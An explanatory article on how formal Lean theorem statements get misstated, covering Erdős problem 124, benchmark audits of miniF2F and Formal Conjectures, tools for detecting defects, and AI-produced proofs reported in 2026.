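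A definition can also turn out to describe nothing. One contributor to *Formal Conjectures* defined polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1, by requiring every coefficient to be odd. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree.

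### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours. The problem had been open for almost 30 years.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers d, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of these bases. If the power 1 = d⁰ counts once for each base, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The known result called Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from such a list if no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1.

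That is easy to show. Let a be the next entry, and for each base d let D be its first power not yet used. The powers of d already used add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), and D is at least a. Adding this up over all the bases gives

total so far ≥ (a − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1)) ≥ a − 1

so a is at most 1 more than the total, as the criterion requires.

The harder version leaves out the low powers. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins with 3, so the criterion fails at once. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn started among Lean users. Erdős and three colleagues posed the harder version in a 1996 paper, and Erdős alone posed the easier one in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. He may have written it down wrong, though Bloom calls this speculation. The mathematician Terence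 Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, also says that Erdős left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found the short proof.

The Lean statement had its own fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the episode as a faulty translation. Bloom's view seems fairer, since the formal theorem answers a question that Erdős asked in print, though it appears to leave open the more interesting question of 1996.

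A correct theorem can also be mistaken for a similar but stronger one. A Lean package listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, disproves an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It shows that, for any constant C, some large sets have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. A benchmark problem with almost the same name requires an exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount, whereas C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The package's description says that its theorem is weaker, but the kernel would accept the proof with or without that warning.

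### How often formal statements are wrong

Misstatements are common even in well-known collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reported errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 contest problems that developers have long used to compare provers.

*Formal Conjectures* reports a more recent audit of its own test set, in which at least 14 of the 100 statements didn't match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a model credit for a result it hadn't proved. The error rate may be lower than in the earlier audit because people review every contribution to the project, though the two audits covered different kinds of problem.

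Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements across the whole collection of 7,559 statements. Almost half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and another 35% came from Lean's conventions. In 16 cases, the source itself was wrong. Models that translate problems make similar mistakes. Two Lean experts examined 100 model-written statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) and found some with only one direction of an "if and only if".

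Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were provably defective and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In a different collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

### Ways of catching a misstatement

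The simplest check looks for risky operations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that finds each subtraction of natural numbers, tries to prove from the statement's own conditions that the result can't be negative, and gives a warning if it can't prove this. It checks division and square roots the same way. It also searches for counterexamples and for conditions that contradict each other. The program produced 4,833 findings on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 statements, including many duplicates. Many of the findings are harmless, but 398 come with a formal proof of the defect. Half of the 398 are axioms in a single benchmark, which let a model "prove" a statement by citing it.

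A proof checker can't detect that a translation into Lean left out part of the question. Language models can, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen because people had already labelled their errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was much better at detecting missing conditions than at judging whether the Lean code preserved the mathematical meaning. *FormalRx* (2026) trains a model to classify the error as one of 29 types, locate the faulty code and write a corrected statement.

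*Formal Conjectures* also uses provers to find misstated theorems. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection, trying to prove and disprove the statements, and most of what it finds are misstatements. A three-line proof of a famous open problem is a reason to recheck the statement. Contributors add small test theorems about each new definition. One such test, that x² + 3x + 1 has only odd coefficients, would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.

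### The proofs of October 2026

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and the next day they had a version that Lean accepted. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. As IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports, the proof depends on a newly constructed differential equation and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

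Two days earlier, on 16 October, the models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the Lean version followed on the 17th. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard.

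Lean verified that the steps in these proofs are valid. People still had to confirm that the formal statements express the intended conjectures and figure out why the proofs work. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Lean code has to define what a computer is and how to count its steps. A definition that allowed unlimited work in one step would make a fast algorithm trivial. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with a colleague, and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking and explanation.

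A theorem statement is easier to trust if someone else wrote it before the proof. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean version used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to notation and similar details, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the theorem to suit its proof.

Even so, the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, according to a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper to understand the result were therefore reading an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

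The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows that a proof can be checked before people understand it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. To trust the result, a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but finding out why the hypothesis is true will take months.

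### Questions that Lean can't yet express

A proof assistant can check an answer only if someone can write the question in its language. In November 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the discussion of problem 124 that no one could yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in Mathlib. The conjecture says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither of these quantities.

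The available problems are therefore a biased sample of mathematics. Number theory accounts for 4,689 of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, partly because its problems need few specialized definitions. Contributors have written 251 files of definitions and results that Mathlib lacks, and are gradually moving them into it. The research group Epoch AI has a benchmark of Erdős problems with the same limit, since it includes only problems whose statements someone can formalize.

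More definitions will help with mathematics, but not with every exact technical question. The Matplotlib bug report didn't specify what should happen to a reloaded figure, so no proof could show which patch was right until somebody decided. Lean also can't check facts about the world. It can prove that "Attention Is All You Need" appeared in 2017 only if someone enters the date as an assumption, and if that person types 2018, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong year.
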